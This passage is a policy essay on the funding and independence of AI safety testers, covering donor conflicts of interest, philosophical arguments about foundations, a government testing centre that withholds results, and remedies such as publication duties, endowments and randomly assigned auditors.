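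On 22 October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it had begun investing in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity, as well as making grants. By default, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys mosquito nets, and neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep them. Coefficient Giving says this prevents it from having a financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work it funds. According to AMF, Coefficient Giving thinks the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, but the shares' future value is uncertain.

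The policy's effect depends on Coefficient Giving's other malaria grants. If AMF sells $100 million of shares and Coefficient Giving then cuts its cash grants to AMF by $100 million, Coefficient Giving has $100 million more to spend elsewhere, as if it had kept the shares. The conflict largely disappears only if the cash grants stay the same.

The policy also does not cover all of the donors' own investments. Jaan Tallinn, who started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large fundraising round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Both men had been giving money to AI safety for years, and an investor who worries about AI may want a voice in a company with similar concerns. But they also gained from Anthropic's growth. The fortune behind Coefficient Giving began with Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is now a frontier developer.

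The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, nor from governments or political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors in several countries, and none is dominant. The rule could cost it a lot of money as AI companies' staff grow richer. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, a gift from employees of shares worth 1 percent of the company would come to $9.65 billion, about five times what all the private funders expect to give in 2026. A group that accepted such gifts could do far more work, but readers would have reason to question its judgements of Anthropic.

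Evidence from medicine suggests that it is reasonable to worry about funders influencing research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies and found that those paid for by the manufacturer were about 27 percent more likely to report favourable results and 34 percent more likely to draw favourable conclusions. Some of the gap may arise because companies sponsor trials of products they already expect to work. But a funder can also shape the published evidence by choosing which questions to study, without asking researchers to misreport their results.

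Donors without shares in AI companies can still withdraw funding over what a grantee says. On 3 October the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew the unpaid part of a grant recommendation because its funders found a researcher's public statements objectionable. The fund did not say that his research was the problem. Donors are free to stop supporting someone, but other grantees have learned that their public remarks can affect their funding.

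### Reich's objection to large foundations, and his defence of them

Critics of philanthropy also object to donors who have no financial interest in the result. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who became a senior adviser to the American testing centre in 2024, sets out the objection in *Just Giving* (2018). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A large foundation uses private wealth to change public life, so it has power over people who never agreed to its plans.
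2. Those people can't vote the foundation's leaders out, and they can't take their custom elsewhere because it sells them nothing.
3. Its donors get tax deductions, so other taxpayers help to pay for decisions they can't influence.
4. In a democracy, power that is publicly subsidised but answers to nobody needs a special justification.

Coefficient Giving fits much of this description. It funds safety research, policy work and training, and is the main funder of Transformer, which reports on AI policy and discloses the connection. Voters can't remove its leaders, but it can't require anyone to do anything, so the first premise is weaker for it than for a regulator. Its power comes mostly from being so much larger than other funders that a grantee it drops may struggle to replace the money.

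Reich thinks foundations can be justified, even though their lack of accountability makes them suspect. Companies need profits fairly soon, and politicians need results before the next election. A foundation answers to neither customers nor voters, so it can pay for experiments that may take decades or fail. If an experiment works, voters can decide whether the state should adopt it.

Cari Tuna makes a similar case in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. She calls the freedom to take risks one of philanthropy's most underused advantages, and admits it means "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet". Her foundation began funding AI safety work in 2015, when most people thought the risks were speculative. Few governments would have funded it then, and the foundation's decision to do so is probably the best example in AI of what Reich has in mind.

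Reich's defence applies better to early research, such as an experiment with an untested training method, than to large campaigns to persuade Congress, in which donors try to settle questions he would leave to voters. His argument that donors can be patient is also weaker if advanced AI is only a few years away. And someone in government has to judge whether the experiments worked. If CAISSI can't publish, American voters have to rely on accounts from companies, donors and the groups that donors support.

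### Weisbrod and Salamon on who fills the gap

Burton Weisbrod, an American economist, gave one reason for private giving in a 1975 essay on the voluntary nonprofit sector. People want different amounts of a public good, but a government has to choose one amount for everyone. Suppose five voters think a testing centre should get $0, $5 million, $10 million, $100 million and $300 million a year. A majority would vote down anything above $10 million, so the centre gets $10 million. The two voters who want more can pay a private group to do more testing.

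Weisbrod's theory fits the funding pattern well, since a few very worried people pay for much more AI safety work than Congress does. It fits public opinion less well. AP describes growing public anxiety about AI, and the House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would double the centre's funding, so the middle voter may want more than $10 million. The theory explains why a government would buy little testing, but not why it would pay for tests and then withhold the results. Donors can't fix that by giving more, because a private group can't publish what only the government has seen.

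Lester Salamon, who studied nonprofits, thought Weisbrod had the order backwards. In a 1987 article, he argued that voluntary groups usually respond to a problem first, and governments step in where those groups fall short. He named four ways in which voluntary groups fall short.

| Failure | What Salamon meant | How it applies to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | Donations are too small or unreliable | Weak for research and testing in 2026, when private giving exceeds the institutes' budgets, but strong for large public defences |
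| Particularism | Donors favour some groups or causes and neglect others | Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for new organisations, automatically rejects ideas unrelated to catastrophic AI risks |
| Paternalism | Whoever has the money decides what others need | A few donors choose which dangers get attention |
| Amateurism | Volunteers do work that needs professionals | Mostly absent, since METR and Resolution employ leading experts |

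The government has some of these weaknesses too, including a kind of particularism. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating AI as a national security matter overshadows its risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. And the White House's first two AI advisers in Trump's second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were known for technology investments rather than for testing models.

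Salamon concluded that governments should raise the money and nonprofits should do much of the work. In American AI testing these roles are partly reversed, since private donors supply the money and the government holds some of the access and knowledge. Government funding would protect testers from donors but leave them exposed to politicians. A group that depended on the Commerce Department for grants might hesitate to publish findings that the department's own centre could not publish.

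### Remedies

A fixed term protects a director who reports bad news if the president can't end it early. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law lets presidents remove members only for specific failings. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force and reports to Trump and his chief of staff in that role, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force is meant to keep America ahead in AI, while the commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

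The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and the president can't remove them. Congress could have the office regularly repeat the chatbot tests it ran in spring 2026. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so the office can publish a finding but can't order a model off the market.

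Congress could also require CAISSI to publish, but such a duty is weak if officials can ignore it or cut the staff who would write the reports. The Pentagon's weapons testing office has a duty to publish, yet in 2026 it moved its annual reports behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to find American weaknesses in the reports. An earlier order from the defence secretary had cut the office's staff by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent.

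A narrower duty would be harder to evade. Suppose that one model in five has a serious flaw, and that a centre tests 50 of 100 models at random. It publishes the 40 clean results and hides the 10 bad ones. The remaining 60 models include 50 that nobody tested, of which 10 are flawed, and the 10 whose results the centre hid. If a reader sees no report on a model, the chance that it is flawed is

20 ÷ 60 ≈ 33 percent,

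so silence is only a mild warning. If the law made the centre list every model it had tested, readers would know that all 10 models with a test and no report were flawed. A real centre would sometimes hold back clean results for security reasons, which would weaken the inference. But a list of names gives away few secrets, and members of Congress would know which results to ask for.

An endowment frees a private tester from having to please donors every year. If the tester spends 4 percent of the fund annually, matching CAISSI's $10 million a year would take a $250 million endowment. Coefficient Giving could give that much from one year's budget. The fund should not hold AI shares, which rules out most ordinary index funds because Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet are among their largest holdings.

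However, nobody could easily correct an endowed tester that became careless or outdated. And if the next few years matter most, spending only 4 percent of the endowment a year is far too slow. Donors could instead put $70 million in a trust that pays the tester $10 million a year for seven years, whatever it finds. That would protect the tester's independence during the period that worries most of the donors, for less than a third of the cost of an endowment.

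A tester with several funders can afford to offend one of them, but counting the funders can be misleading. Suppose a group gets $4 million from Coefficient Giving and $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It seems to depend equally on two sources. Moskovitz is paying 46 percent of that fund's main round in 2026, however, so about $1.8 million of the second grant is his. If all of the first grant is too, he supplies

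(4 + 1.8) ÷ 8 ≈ 73 percent

of the group's money. Coefficient Giving raised over $200 million from other donors in 2025, so the true share would probably be lower. A group that wants to be independent should trace its money back to the people who gave it.

Testers paid by AI companies need a different remedy. Factories in Gujarat, India, had to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for a random half of 473 factories. Their auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings rechecked by other engineers. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, but about 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and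 the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

Gujarat's arrangement could also work for the outside reviews that the companies promised in the White House accord, although judging whether a model is deceptive is much harder than measuring smoke, and America has only a few frontier developers while Gujarat had hundreds of factories. Each company would pay a fixed sum into a fund, and someone else would choose its evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose their current evaluators themselves, could start such a fund now.
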